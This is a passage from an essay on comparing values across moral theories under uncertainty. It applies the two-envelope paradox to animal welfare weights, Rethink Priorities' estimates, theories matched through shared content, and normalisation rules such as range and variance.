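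It also makes the elephants and the human tie. Shiller replied that no formula using only the ratios can be right, and the money puzzle supports his claim. Ali has $10, and Baba's envelope contains $20 or $5. The geometric mean of those two sums is $10, which would leave Ali indifferent, although swapping gains him $2.50 on average. The formula also fails on Karnofsky's human-centric view, because any chance that a chicken counts for nothing makes its geometric mean zero.

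Neither a stable unit nor a prior helps with what Shiller calls the metric locality problem, which is that values may have meaning only within one theory. Nobody can say how many euros equal 80 degrees Fahrenheit. It makes more sense to ask whether Nigel Richards is better at Scrabble than Magnus Carlsen is at chess, but there may still be no answer. To convert between two ordinary scales, you have to match them at two points. Fahrenheit and Celsius agree at −40, and a difference of 100 degrees Celsius is a difference of 180 degrees Fahrenheit. Those two facts are enough to convert any temperature. If two moral theories share a zero, converting between them takes one more match.

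A shared zero is not enough without a shared unit, even for one person's own preferences. Tomasik quotes AlexMennen's example of someone who prefers C to B and B to A. She thinks the gap between A and C is equally likely to be two or ten times the gap between A and B. She can have B for certain or a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of C and an 80 per cent chance of A. If A is 0 and B is 1, then C is worth 6 on average, so the gamble is worth 1.2 and beats B. If A is 0 and C is 1, then B is worth 0.3 on average and beats the gamble, which is worth 0.2.

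Shiller points out that the metric locality problem threatens any solution to the other two. A unit can't stay the same size across theories if it is meaningless to compare sizes between them, and a prior over amounts of value needs a scale for measuring those amounts. Solutions to the money puzzle didn't need to provide such a scale because the amounts were already in dollars.

Carr makes the same point more formally in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*. If a value function can be rescaled without changing what it represents, averaging the functions of two theories is like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Carr imagines one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither theory gives a planner a rate of exchange between happiness and virtue. But Carr calls this the "easy" problem, and thinks proposals for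 matching theories through their points of agreement or their structure give grounds for optimism, though each faces serious objections. Tomasik considers the moral version unsolvable and prefers a bargaining procedure between the views. His argument shows that the two value functions alone do not fix a multiplier, but leaves open whether something else could.

### Is the strength of a pain a matter of fact?

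Rethink Priorities' Moral Weights Project estimated how much welfare various farmed species are capable of, relative to humans. It combined models based on different proxies, including brain size and behaviour that suggests aversion. If Tomasik's dividing line is right and those models are rival moral views, averaging them is a mistake.

Shiller argues that the project's weights for animals are empirical estimates rather than moral judgments. The project assumes hedonism throughout and treats each proxy as evidence of how strongly an animal can feel pleasure and pain. On this reading, someone who gives an elephant a quarter of a human's weight because of its neurons is guessing how much the elephant feels. If she chose the same number because she believed that a pain matters more when it involves more neurons, regardless of how it feels, she would be making a moral claim. Shiller admits that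 the project included one explicitly moral model, about higher and lower pleasures, but says that removing it would not change the results much.

Shulman and Tomasik doubt that the evidence points to any further fact. As Shiller reports their view, "suffering" is partly a moral concept, and the physical facts about an animal do not determine which of its states count as suffering. Shulman added that the proxies may not be evidence of anything beneath them. Once we know how a shrimp behaves and how its nervous system works, all that remains is to decide how to classify its states. Tomasik's factual example works only because it defines pleasure as a firing rate in certain brain regions. Someone has to choose that definition, and measuring more elephants would not show which one to choose.

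Shiller replies that this view is more plausible for insects than for chickens. He is fairly confident that insects lack the kind of mental state that underlies human consciousness, so it may be unclear what would count as suffering in their case. If the facts don't settle this, he thinks the estimates could also be indeterminate, without the uncertainty becoming moral. He also says that denying that there is any fact about welfare capacity would undermine the project's aims rather than its method. That defends the averaging, but a donor who wants to use the numbers needs both the aims and the method to be sound.

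Even if Shiller is right that the question is factual, the averages could still be wrong. The player with the envelopes also faces a purely factual question, and she goes wrong if she has no prior over the amounts. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on the essay, accepted that a prior would remove the problem, but said he had never seen anyone state one for how good or bad conscious experience could be. He suspected this was because the question is about values and has no common unit. The Moral Weights Project does without such a prior by setting human welfare capacity at 1 in every model, on the ground that people know directly how much their own pain hurts.

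## Can human experience serve as the common unit?

Shiller argues that people know how bad their own pain is, whatever the truth about other animals. His example is a person with a migraine, who would feel no better or worse on learning exactly how chicken suffering compares with human suffering. If this is right, a planner can hold human welfare fixed, as Ali could with the sum in his envelope, and treat the chicken's welfare as the unknown.

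St. Jules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, defends this view at length. The envelope problem had made him very sceptical of such comparisons until late 2023. He now argues that people who learn the brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion don't conclude that their own suffering matters less than they had thought, because they value the experience itself, which theories of consciousness try to explain. Two such theories can therefore disagree about almost everything and still be trying to explain the same pain.

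He compares the discovery that animals suffer to the discovery that ice is water. Someone who learns that ice is water finds more water in the world than she thought there was, but the lakes are as full as before. Likewise, someone who becomes convinced that chickens suffer finds more suffering in the world, but human suffering is as bad as before. This comparison gives Karnofsky's method A the principle it lacked.

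Nobody can use a chicken's pain as a unit in the same way. A planner could define a unit by pointing to a painful event in a hen's life, but Shiller notes that the planner could not remember or imagine how it felt, and so could not use it to judge trade-offs. The planner also can't rule out that the hen feels nothing.

On this account, most of the doubt about animals is factual, but Shiller says this holds only if people have reliable access to the strength of their own feelings and feelings are what determines moral importance. He does not claim that human welfare has the same value on every moral theory.

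### Setting humans to 1

The Moral Weights Project uses human welfare as the common unit. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* defines an animal's welfare range as the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at any one time. The human range is 1 in every model, and Shiller takes 0 to be the value of not existing as a subject of welfare. He argues that a score of 0.3 means the same in all the models because they share these two points. If he is right, the average of 1.25 in Tomasik's example is a sound reason to spare the elephants, and using elephants as the unit is a mistake because their value differs between the theories.

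Because no instrument measures how intense a pleasure or pain is, the researchers asked what such feelings are for, such as helping an animal learn or choose between options. They then searched the scientific literature for over 100 traits that might vary with those functions. They built several models from these traits and combined them by simulation, drawing values at random from each model many times. Finally, they adjusted the results for how fast each species may experience time and for the probability that it is sentient.

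| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The figures are meant to convert changes in an animal's welfare into human terms. They leave out how long each animal lives, so the chicken's median does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, and each range extends as far above neutral as below it. If a hen in a conventional cage is half as badly off as she could be, and a hen in a cage-free barn a quarter as badly off, moving a hen from cage to barn improves her welfare by a quarter of the negative half of her range. That is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 of the gap between a neutral human life and one in full health, or about nine days of healthy human life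 for each year the hen spends in the barn.

A fixed human unit does not make the estimates for other species reliable. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that the estimates rest mostly on a model that counts how many of 48 traits a species has. An animal can score low because nobody has studied it, and the model counts both shrimp and bonobos simply as social. Bob Fischer, who led the work on the project's book, accepted these criticisms and called the models toy models. He added that the errors push in different directions, and that the researchers deliberately avoided assuming differences between species that they couldn't justify. That default won't persuade a planner who starts out expecting large differences.

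### More than one human unit

People care about more than one kind of experience, and about some things that are not experiences. St. Jules concedes that this brings the paradox back. Suppose someone thinks that satisfying a certain considered preference is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as avoiding a certain pain. As with the human and the elephants, whichever she holds fixed, the other is worth 1.25 times as much on average. The preference and the pain belong to the same human being, so she can't settle which one to hold fixed by choosing human units.

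The choice can matter a great deal for animals. Suppose a human has one such pain and one such preference at stake, while a chicken has only the pain, at half the strength. Suppose also that the preference is equally likely to matter 1,000 times as much as the pain or a thousandth as much.

| Held fixed | Human total | Chicken total | Chicken relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pain = 1 | about 501 | 0.5 | about 1/1,000 |
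| The preference = 1 | about 501 | about 250 | about 1/2 |

Rethink Priorities avoids this by assuming that only pleasure and pain matter. It estimates that dropping the assumption would lower the animals' scores by about two thirds, not much more, because pleasure and pain are very important on most other theories of welfare. That seems reasonable for someone who already has a rough exchange rate between pain and other goods, but someone who is unsure of the rate by a factor of 1,000 has no such estimate to rely on.

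Duties and rights could also serve as the unit, and St. Jules says he is unsure how to weigh even some of his own pains against one another. He proposes calculating the value of everything separately for each reference point. The planner can add up the results if she knows the conversion rates between reference points. Otherwise, she needs a method that doesn't require a common scale, such as a moral parliament, in which delegates representing the theories bargain or vote.

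He also looks for a conclusion that holds for every reference point. Let H be the strength of some moral reason as it applies to a human, and C its strength as it applies to a chicken, both measured in the same unit. Suppose that for any strength x,

P(C ≥ x/100) ≥ ½ × P(H ≥ x).

In words, a chicken is at least half as likely as a human to have a reason of this kind that is at least a hundredth as strong. Adding up over all values of x gives E(C) ≥ 0.005 × E(H), where 0.005 is the figure from Karnofsky's method A. If the condition holds for every reference point, the chicken's expected value is at least 1/200 of the human's whichever reference point is used.

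The condition is plausible for pain. St. Jules thinks there is at least a 5 per cent chance that a broken bone hurts a chicken about as much as it hurts a person. The condition is harder to defend for duties. Kant thought we owe duties directly only to rational beings, and later philosophers such as Tom Regan extended a broadly Kantian position to animals. St. Jules leaves open whether Regan's duties are the same as Kant's or different and perhaps much weaker. My-species-first planners might reject the condition here, and so might anyone who thinks that rationality is the source of a duty, since they have a reason to doubt that a chicken has even a small share in it.

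### Aliens who reason the same way

Even if only one kind of experience matters, an alien could argue for alien units just as a human argues for human ones. In a comment on Shiller's essay, titotal imagines a human and an alien who meet in space, each with a companion. An accident sets both companions adrift, and only one can be rescued. The human companion is slightly closer. For simplicity, titotal stipulates that moral worth is proportional to the number of neurons.

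The human thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that aliens have as many neurons as humans, a 25 per cent chance that they have ten times as many and a 25 per cent chance that they have a tenth. The alien companion is then worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 3.025

humans, so the human should go after the alien. But the alien, reasoning in the same way, values the human companion at 3.025 aliens. For titotal this shows that the method is wrong, and that both rescuers should simply save whoever is closer.

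Shiller doesn't think it is clearly wrong, because each rescuer has evidence that the other lacks. He also asks titotal to consider a bet that costs $1 and pays $1, $10 or 10 cents with the same three probabilities. Most people would take this bet, so anyone who thinks they should refuse the same odds when lives are at stake has to explain why.

The money puzzle suggests that each of them is partly right. Neurons are a common unit, so the rescuers can have a prior over absolute numbers. Suppose every spacefaring species has 10, 100 or 1,000 billion neurons per brain. When two species meet, each of the three ways for them to have equal numbers has probability 0.2, and each of the four ways for one to have ten times as many as the other has probability 0.1.

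| Own neurons (billions) | Probability | Other species' expected neurons (billions) | Other species relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 40 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 302.5 | 3.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 700 | 0.7 |

Humans are close to the middle row, where titotal's figure is correct. If the aliens are in that row too, each species has good reason to favour the other, just as two players who find $20 and $40 can both want to swap. But the figure can't be correct in every row. A species with 1,000 billion neurons should favour its own companion, and a species that has not yet counted its neurons should expect both to have 343 billion. So titotal is right to reject a rule that every species should multiply the other's value by 3.025, no matter what it knows about itself.

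Talking would also help, because in this example an alien who announces the figure 3.025 reveals that it has 100 billion neurons. The human then knows that the companions are equal, and should save the closer one. Shiller similarly says that reaching the same conclusion may be evidence of having the same number of neurons.

Feelings are harder to describe to others than neuron counts. St. Jules accepts that humans and aliens might agree on nearly all the facts and still each favour the other species, because neither can fully explain to the other what its suffering is like. He finds this no more objectionable than two utilitarians disagreeing about what welfare consists of, and suggests that the two species could trade. He also points out that chickens hold no such view about us, so respect for other points of view gives us no reason to use chicken experience as the unit. That is true, but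 a chicken's ability to make the calculation doesn't affect whether ours is correct.

The same problem arises between humans. Another commenter on St. Jules's post observed that each of us knows only our own consciousness, and that some people may feel things more intensely than others. If I think my neighbour is equally likely to feel pain twice or half as strongly as I do, I should value her pain at 1.25 times mine, and by the same reasoning she should value mine at 1.25 times hers. A society of perfect altruists who reasoned this way would be making a mistake, since they can't all feel less than average. The commenter raised similar doubts about memory and self-deception, and St. Jules largely agreed.

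### A predictable loss

Lukas Finnveden used the symmetry to argue that people who follow the method lose money. He imagines a human who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain and is about to experience them again. She has to decide whether to benefit humans or aliens, and thinks an alien may be worth half as much as a human, the same, or twice as much. She knows nothing about either kind of experience, so she is indifferent and accepts a penny to switch from aliens to humans. When her feelings return, whatever they are like, she uses them as her unit, finds that aliens are worth more on average, and pays two pennies to switch back. She is certain to end up benefiting aliens, as she was at the start, but with a penny less.

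Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on St. Jules's post, gave a version of the case in which nobody loses their memory. Two people think that bed nets are equally likely to do twice as much good as deworming or half as much. One studies nets and the other studies deworming, and each becomes 10 per cent more effective in her own field. Each then fixes the value of the programme she has studied and calculates that the other programme is worth 1.25 times as much in expectation. So they switch fields, and both waste their expertise. Before they began studying, both would have preferred to commit to staying in their own fields.

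St. Jules replied that no human is ever in the starting position of Finnveden's agent. He argued that people form their concept of suffering from their own pain, so they have human units from the beginning and no one can offer them the first trade. He thinks an AI could be in that position, and could use a method that needs no common unit. He added that an agent who knows she is human can foresee what she will conclude, and should favour aliens from the start.

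This protects real people from Finnveden's trade, but it doesn't show that their weights are correct. A player who has already opened her envelope can't be tricked into a blind swap, but she can still be wrong about what the other envelope is likely to contain. The reply also doesn't help with the bed nets, where both people start out ignorant. St. Jules was reluctant to have them commit in advance, because each would later regret it, though he was also drawn to the argument that each knows there is evidence that would change her mind.

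Shiller's more basic objection is that an agent who learns how intense human experience is must already have had a prior over how intense it could be, and another for aliens. Suppose she thought that one species' experience was worth N and the other's N/2, without knowing which was which. If she then finds that human experience is worth N, she can infer that the alien's is worth N/2, and she has no reason to switch. Finnveden's argument produces the loss only if the alien's experience is equally likely to be worth half or twice as much as a human's, whatever the agent finds human experience to be worth.

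Shiller describes two kinds of prior that would allow this. One is asymmetric. If human experience can be worth at most N, alien experience must be able to reach 2N, but then she should have favoured aliens before she felt anything and refused the first penny. The other gives every possible value a probability of zero, which leads to predictable losses even without the envelope problem.

The same restrictions apply to money. The asymmetric prior corresponds to Ali's situation, and the improper prior to the endless run of equally likely sums. Shiller considers only finite cases, which excludes a third possibility, a prior like Broome's that is proper and symmetric but has an infinite average. With that prior, the calculation would favor aliens however intense the agent's own experience was, even though half and twice would not be equally likely. Shiller's reply succeeds when the average is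 finite. An agent whose prior is also proper and symmetric will sometimes find her own experience so intense that she should stay with humans.

But a planner who accepts this defence also has to use such a prior, which is what Cotton-Barratt had asked for. Finnveden points out that the prior would change how people estimate the value of animals. About half of people should be surprised by how intense their own experience is, and should count that as evidence that humans matter more relative to animals. The Moral Weights Project, which uses no such prior, would give a chicken the same score if human pain were ten times as intense.

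Fixing human welfare as the unit may be almost right if the prior over the intensity of experiences is very wide. Another animal's pain can then be equally likely to be half or twice as intense as a human's, except near the limits of the prior, as with the amounts of money in the two envelopes. The method would go wrong if human pain is close to the most intense that any creature can feel. A planner who suspects that it is should lower her estimates for other animals.

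It is unclear how she could find out where human pain falls in that range. One of St. Jules's critics imagines a robot that has no feelings but has worked out that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe. If God told the robot that a stubbed toe was worth −1 units, or −0.001 units, it would find neither answer surprising. The critic thinks theories of welfare have the same limitation, because they predict only ratios. So a planner must also ask how human welfare compares between theories. For example, if the amount of feeling grows with the square of the number of neurons rather than in direct proportion, humans might have far more of it.

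The answer can change the result by a large factor. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 in a theory on which a chicken has a ten-billionth of a human's welfare, and 0.1 in a theory on which a chicken has a hundredth. If human welfare is the same on both theories, a chicken is worth about a thousandth of a human. If human welfare is 1,000 times greater on the first theory, a chicken is worth about a millionth of a human.

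St. Jules would hold human welfare fixed, because both theories are meant to explain the same experiences. Similarly, when physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's, both theories had to fit the same falling apples. This seems right for a pain that someone has felt, since a theory that implied a stronger pain would have to be adjusted to fit. But the adjustment works only between theories about how brains produce feelings, because two moral theories can agree on how much a migraine hurts and still disagree about how much it matters.

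## Can theories be compared through what they agree on?

Two moral theories that disagree about how much a migraine matters can still agree about other things, and a planner might use one of those points of agreement as a common unit. In an easy case, Shiller compares hedonism with what he calls "hedonism+", which agrees with it about pleasure and pain but also gives some value to personal autonomy, so that a more autonomous life can be better even if it is less pleasant. Because the two theories explain the badness of pain in the same way, Shiller thinks it reasonable to treat a given pain as equally bad on both. That fixes the multiplier, and the value of autonomy follows from how hedonism+ trades it against pleasure.

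Theories can be compared through what they agree on only if they share reasons as well as verdicts. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested that if two theories agree about the relative size of two differences in value, they also agree about the absolute size. He dropped the idea because of an objection that MacAskill and colleagues illustrate with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. In their example, Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live to 25 if someone saves her. On both theories, saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first. For a utilitarian who counts years of life, each rescue is worth 25 − 16 = 9. For a prioritarian who takes the square root of a person's years, each is worth √25 − √16 = 1. Sepielli's rule therefore makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian units. But if Annie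 and Betty are 64 and would live to 73, each rescue is worth √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 to the prioritarian and still 9 to the utilitarian, so the same rule makes one prioritarian unit equal to about 17 utilitarian units.

### Theories that share their reasons

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for groups of theories whose common principles are strong enough to support comparisons. He calls them comparability classes. In his main example, Clara judges acts only by their outcomes. She is sure that pleasure matters but unsure about beauty, with a credence of *p* in a theory that counts only pleasure and 1 − *p* in a theory that counts both. Tarsney measures pleasure in hedons and defines an aestheton as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the theory that counts both. If a hedon has the same value on both theories, an option's expected value is

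*p* × hedons + (1 − *p*) × (hedons + aesthetons) = hedons + (1 − *p*) × aesthetons.

With a credence of 0.6 in the pleasure-only theory, Clara should give up one hedon for anything more than 2.5 aesthetons.

Clara can also compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only knowledge, even though they have nothing in common, if she has some credence in a third theory that values both.

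Comparisons through shared values can conflict, though. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is unsure between three theories. The first trades pleasure for knowledge at one to one, the second trades knowledge for beauty at one to one, and the third makes a unit of beauty worth two of pleasure. If each good has the same value on every theory that includes it, a unit of pleasure is worth one of knowledge, which is worth one of beauty, which is worth two of pleasure. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Tarsney would say that this person needs some belief to explain why pleasure matters more on one theory than on another. They think this begs the question, because a sceptic about comparisons denies that the person needs such a belief.

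In other cases there is a match, but it is harder to find. Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to the interests of people below some threshold of welfare. That theory could value the badly off more than utilitarianism does or the well off less, and Tarsney thinks this depends on how the theory explains the extra weight. The badly off count for more if deprivation is a further evil on top of the unhappiness it causes, while the well off count for less if people who already have enough can't reasonably demand equal concern from others. With even credences, a benefit to a badly off person is worth 1.5 times the same benefit to a well-off person on the first reading and 1.33 times on the second. Tarsney thinks that even if the theory offers no explanation, the ratio should fall somewhere in this range. Simone then knows what to do unless her choice depends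 on where in that range it falls.

The approach also works for some theories with absolute prohibitions. Suppose David thinks that a prohibition applies whenever an act is more likely than not to violate it. He could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten people. He is 80 per cent confident that Thomas is an innocent threat rather than a malicious one and, independently, 60 per cent confident that killing innocent threats is wrong. The probability that killing Thomas would violate a prohibition is 48 per cent, so David may kill him. He needs no multiplier, because the theories share the same threshold.

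Tarsney has no general solution for someone torn between utilitarianism and a Kantian theory, and he concedes that comparability classes may be "few, small, and far between". Utilitarians and Kantians agree about some things, but it matters which point of agreement a planner uses to compare the theories. In a case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a slightly harmful lie. He is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism, on which saving the ten is worth 10 and the lie is worth −0.01. On the Kantian-style theory in their case, lying is infinitely bad. Suppose instead that, on that theory, the lie is 1,000 times as bad as saving the ten is good.

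| Held equal on both theories | Kantian value of saving the ten | Kantian value of the lie | Average value of lying to save them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the ten | 10 | −10,000 | about −90 |
| The lie | 0.00001 | −0.01 | about 9.9 |

Doing nothing scores 0, so Doug should lie if the theories agree about how bad the lie is, but not if they agree about how good it is to save the ten. MacAskill and colleagues find it more intuitive to match the theories on saving lives, but they aren't certain this is right.

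### A scale for every theory

MacAskill and colleagues think that two theories can differ in scale even if they rank every option and every gamble alike. For example, Sophie used to give her friends' welfare a weight of, say, 10 and strangers' a weight of 1, but now thinks that everyone counts equally. She might have concluded that friendship adds no value, so everyone gets a weight of 1, or that she should treat everyone as a friend, so everyone gets a weight of 10. Either way, she is now a utilitarian and would make the same choices. But she might feel disappointed in the first case and newly connected to strangers in the second. If she also had some credence in a theory of rights, utilitarianism would have ten times as much influence in the second case as in the first.

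MacAskill and colleagues explain the difference by comparing choiceworthiness with mass. It seems to make sense to imagine a world exactly like ours except that everything has twice the mass. If so, an object's mass is a property of the object itself, not just a matter of how it compares with other objects. They suggest that options have amounts of choiceworthiness in the same way, and that moral theories make competing claims about those amounts. Each multiplier in the truth-or-lie case then belongs to a different utilitarian theory, and the agent can use the ordinary methods of ethics to decide how much credence to give each theory. For example, it would be hard to believe a version of prioritarianism on which an extra healthy year for someone in a rich country matters a million times as much as utilitarians think.

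This account allows a comparison between any two theories that assign amounts of choiceworthiness, including a Kantian theory and a utilitarian one, though MacAskill and colleagues accept that it may not cover theories that deny there are such amounts. But spreading credence over several multipliers can bring back the two-envelope problem. Suppose the agent in the truth-or-lie case thinks the right multiplier is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000. If she holds the Kantian stakes fixed, the average multiplier is 500.5, far above the 55 at which lying wins, so she should lie. If she holds the utilitarian stakes fixed, the Kantian stakes are either what Baker gave or a thousandth of that, which averages to about half of Baker's figures. This is equivalent to a multiplier of about 2, so she should tell the truth.

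If choiceworthiness comes in absolute amounts, the agent could use a prior over those amounts to choose between these averages, as in the money puzzle. But her intuitions are mostly about how theories compare with one another, and she may not be able to tell from them whether the Kantian stakes or the utilitarian ones are the uncertain quantity.

### Starting from the decision

Another approach, suggested by Jacob Ross, is to infer how theories compare from judgments about what an uncertain person should do. Suppose the agent in the truth-or-lie case concludes that she should start lying once her credence in utilitarianism reaches 90 per cent. At that point the reasons for and against lying balance, so 0.9 × *k* × 1 = 0.1 × 110, and the multiplier *k* is about 12.

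MacAskill and colleagues object that this gets the explanation backwards. Suppose Kate has a credence of 0.2 in Peter Singer's view that she has strong duties to the poor, and 0.8 in the common-sense view that she may spend her money on herself. It seems right for her to donate, but only because she can already see that much more is at stake if Singer is right.

Stefan Riedener defends a more developed account, which he calls constructivist. He holds that comparisons between theories are the result of an ideal deliberation about what to do, governed by norms for forming beliefs, and do not hold independently of the people who are uncertain. One such norm is conservatism, under which a person should change her views no more than she has to. Sophie would violate it if she decided, as she became a utilitarian, that strangers matter a million times as much as she used to think.

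This account doesn't need abstract amounts of choiceworthiness, and it can compare any pair of theories for which the deliberation has a definite result. It has the same weakness as Tarsney's. Someone who has always been torn between Kant and utilitarianism has no earlier view to conserve, so the norms may not settle the multiplier. The account also seems to allow two planners with different starting points to reach different multipliers without either being mistaken, which is awkward if they have to share a budget.

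Jennifer Carr's 2020 proposal, which she summarises in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, leaves theories out of the calculation, so there is no need to convert between their scales. The agent has credences about how choiceworthy each option is by whatever standard is true, and uses them to calculate a weighted average. For example, the agent might give a credence of 1/3 to the claim that lying is 110 units worse than telling the truth, and 2/3 to the claim that it is 1 unit better.

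But she still has to explain why those figures are 110 and 1 rather than 110 and 1,000. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, argues that Carr's method does not avoid the need to justify such comparisons, because they arise even when no theories are being compared. One of Aboodi's examples is doubt about whether the suffering of fish is as bad in itself as human suffering. A person can have this doubt without holding any general theory, and she would still have to decide whether equality means that fish matter more than she thought or that humans matter less. Aboodi still thinks Carr's method can be made to work.

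None of these methods can average in a theory that only ranks options. Such a theory could rank giving $4,999 to a malaria charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both, but it could not imply that the bombing is *much* worse. Carr calls this the "hard" problem, though she doubts that many credible theories only rank options. She suggests that some theories assign ranges rather than exact values. A Kantian theory of that sort would at best have a range of multipliers.

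### The advantage of counting more things

Matching theories on shared content should work for two versions of utilitarianism that disagree only about who counts, if it works anywhere. On a simple person-affecting view, only people who exist now matter, while on the total view everyone who will ever live matters. MacAskill and colleagues think the natural match gives existing people the same value on both views.

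Suppose a planner can fund either clinics that will save 100,000 people now alive or a programme that lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. There are 7 billion people alive, and MacAskill and colleagues estimate that at least 10 trillion more can be expected if humanity has even a one in ten chance of lasting as long as a typical mammal species. If each life saved or made possible counts as 1, the programme is worth 7,000 existing lives and 10 million future ones.

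| Option | Person-affecting view | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Extinction programme | 7,000 | 10,007,000 |

The clinics are better by 93,000 on the person-affecting view, and the programme is better by 9,907,000 on the total view. So the planner should fund the programme if her credence in the total view is above 0.93 per cent.

The reason is the same as in Clara's formula. An existing life is worth 1 on both views, so its average value is 1 whatever her credences are. A future life is worth 1 on the total view and 0 on the person-affecting view, so its average value equals her credence in the total view. If she is 99 per cent confident in the person-affecting view, a future life still counts for a hundredth of an existing one, and there are enough future lives to outweigh the existing ones. The person-affecting view could offset this only if existing people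 mattered more on that view than on the total view, but the match sets those values equal. If they mattered 100 times as much, the threshold would rise from 0.93 per cent to 48 per cent. Karnofsky's method A favours the animal-inclusive view for the same reason.

MacAskill and colleagues accept the result, because they think a moral theory with more at stake should have more influence. They compare this to a case from before the first atomic test, when the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had ruled this out, it would have dominated any calculation about whether to go ahead. Nobody would have decided that the end of the world must be less bad than it seems just to limit the influence of Teller's hypothesis. Shiller also says it isn't obvious to him that favouring theories that count more things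 is wrong, and that anyone who finds it unacceptable can give up maximising expected choiceworthiness instead.

Brian Hedden describes a related case in which he finds the total view's influence absurd. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness equals one unit of average happiness, a planner should adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident that only the average matters. But equating the two units is odd, because giving one person a unit of happiness raises the total and the average by the same amount only in a population of one. If the two views agree instead about the value of making one person happier in a population of 6 billion, she should reject the policy once her confidence in the average view exceeds 67 per cent. For a population of 24 billion, the threshold is 33 per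 cent. Hedden's case is therefore a better objection to equating the two units than to the total view's influence, although MacAskill and colleagues admit it is hard to choose a population size without being arbitrary.

The planner with the clinics can't reply in this way, because an existing person counts for the same on the total view however many others there are. A better reply is that her case differs from Teller's. In his case, a single value function makes a death equally bad whether or not the atmosphere ignites, whereas the match has to assume that an existing person matters equally on both of her moral views. By Shiller's standard, that requires the views to value the person for the same reasons, and they may not. On one version of the person-affecting view, helping people matters because each of them has a claim to help, while on the total view it may matter because it adds to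 the welfare in the world. If those are her reasons, she has no basis for assuming that the two values are equal. But if she thinks of the total view as her own view with more people added, it is hard to see how she could refuse the match.

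## What happens when each theory is rescaled by rule?

The planner with the clinics could put her two views on one scale because both count people who are alive now. Utilitarianism and Kantianism share much less. A normalisation rule puts theories' value functions on one scale without relying on anything they have in common. The planner picks a numerical feature of a value function, such as the difference in value between the worst outcome and the best, and rescales every theory so that this feature is the same size in each. Then she averages as before.

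Any such rule ends the reversals in the truth-or-lie case. If someone multiplies the utilitarian numbers by 1,000, the distance from worst to best is also multiplied by 1,000, so dividing by that distance gives the same figures as before. The planner can therefore start with either theory's unit, though her result depends heavily on which rule she uses.

### Five rules

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper about improving the long-term future, lists five rules, each of which divides a theory's value function V by a different quantity. It says that philosophers do not agree on which rule is correct.

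| Rule | Divide V by |
|---|---|
| Range | V(best) − V(worst) |
| Best-to-zero | V(best) − V(*z*) |
| Worst-to-zero | V(*z*) − V(worst) |
| Variance | σ, the standard deviation of V |
| Standard value | the difference between V(*s*) and V(*t*) |

The best and worst outcomes can differ between theories. The outcome *z* has zero value, and the planner chooses the pair *s* and *t*. Doug's case already used the standard value rule, once with the value of the rescue held equal across theories and once with the value of the lie held equal. The standard deviation measures how widely a theory's values spread around their mean. To find it, the planner weights each outcome, takes the weighted average of the squared distances from the mean, which is the variance, and then takes the square root.

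Suppose there are four outcomes, o1 to o4, and she gives equal credence to two theories. Theory A assigns them the values 0, 0, 0 and 100, so only o4 has any value above zero. Theory B assigns them 3, 2, 1 and 0, so o1 is best. With equal weights on the outcomes, A has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 43.3, while B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. For the rules that need a zero, let o3 be the outcome with zero value.

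| Rule | Gap between o1 and o4 on A | Gap on B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Best-to-zero | 1 | 1.5 | o1 |
| Worst-to-zero | undefined | 3 | none |
| Variance | 2.31 | 2.68 | o1 |
| Standard value, with o3 and o4 | 1 | 3 | o1 |

Since the credences are equal, the theory with the larger gap determines the choice. The worst-to-zero rule fails because nothing is worse than zero on A, so it would divide by zero. The standard value rule would fail in the same way if it used o2 and o3, which have equal value on A. If the planner instead made the gap between o1 and o4 the same size on both theories, she would get a tie.

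### The case for variance

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the range rule for the options in a single decision, and compared it to counting all votes equally however strongly each voter feels. Andrew Sepielli objected that the rule was arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance from the mean to the maximum. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier made a similar complaint about the "zero-one" rule, which sets every person's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, answer that there is a principled way to choose, which is to give theories with equal credence an equal say in what the decision-maker does.

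Sepielli's alternative fails this test. Turning theory A upside down gives a theory with values of 100, 100, 100 and 0. With equal credences, the two theories should cancel out. But A's mean is 75 below its maximum and the inverted theory's mean is 25 below, so equalising that distance gives the inverted theory three times as much influence. Sen's example of a rival rule amounts to equalising the distance from the minimum to the mean, which gives A three times as much. The range and variance rules give the two theories equal influence.

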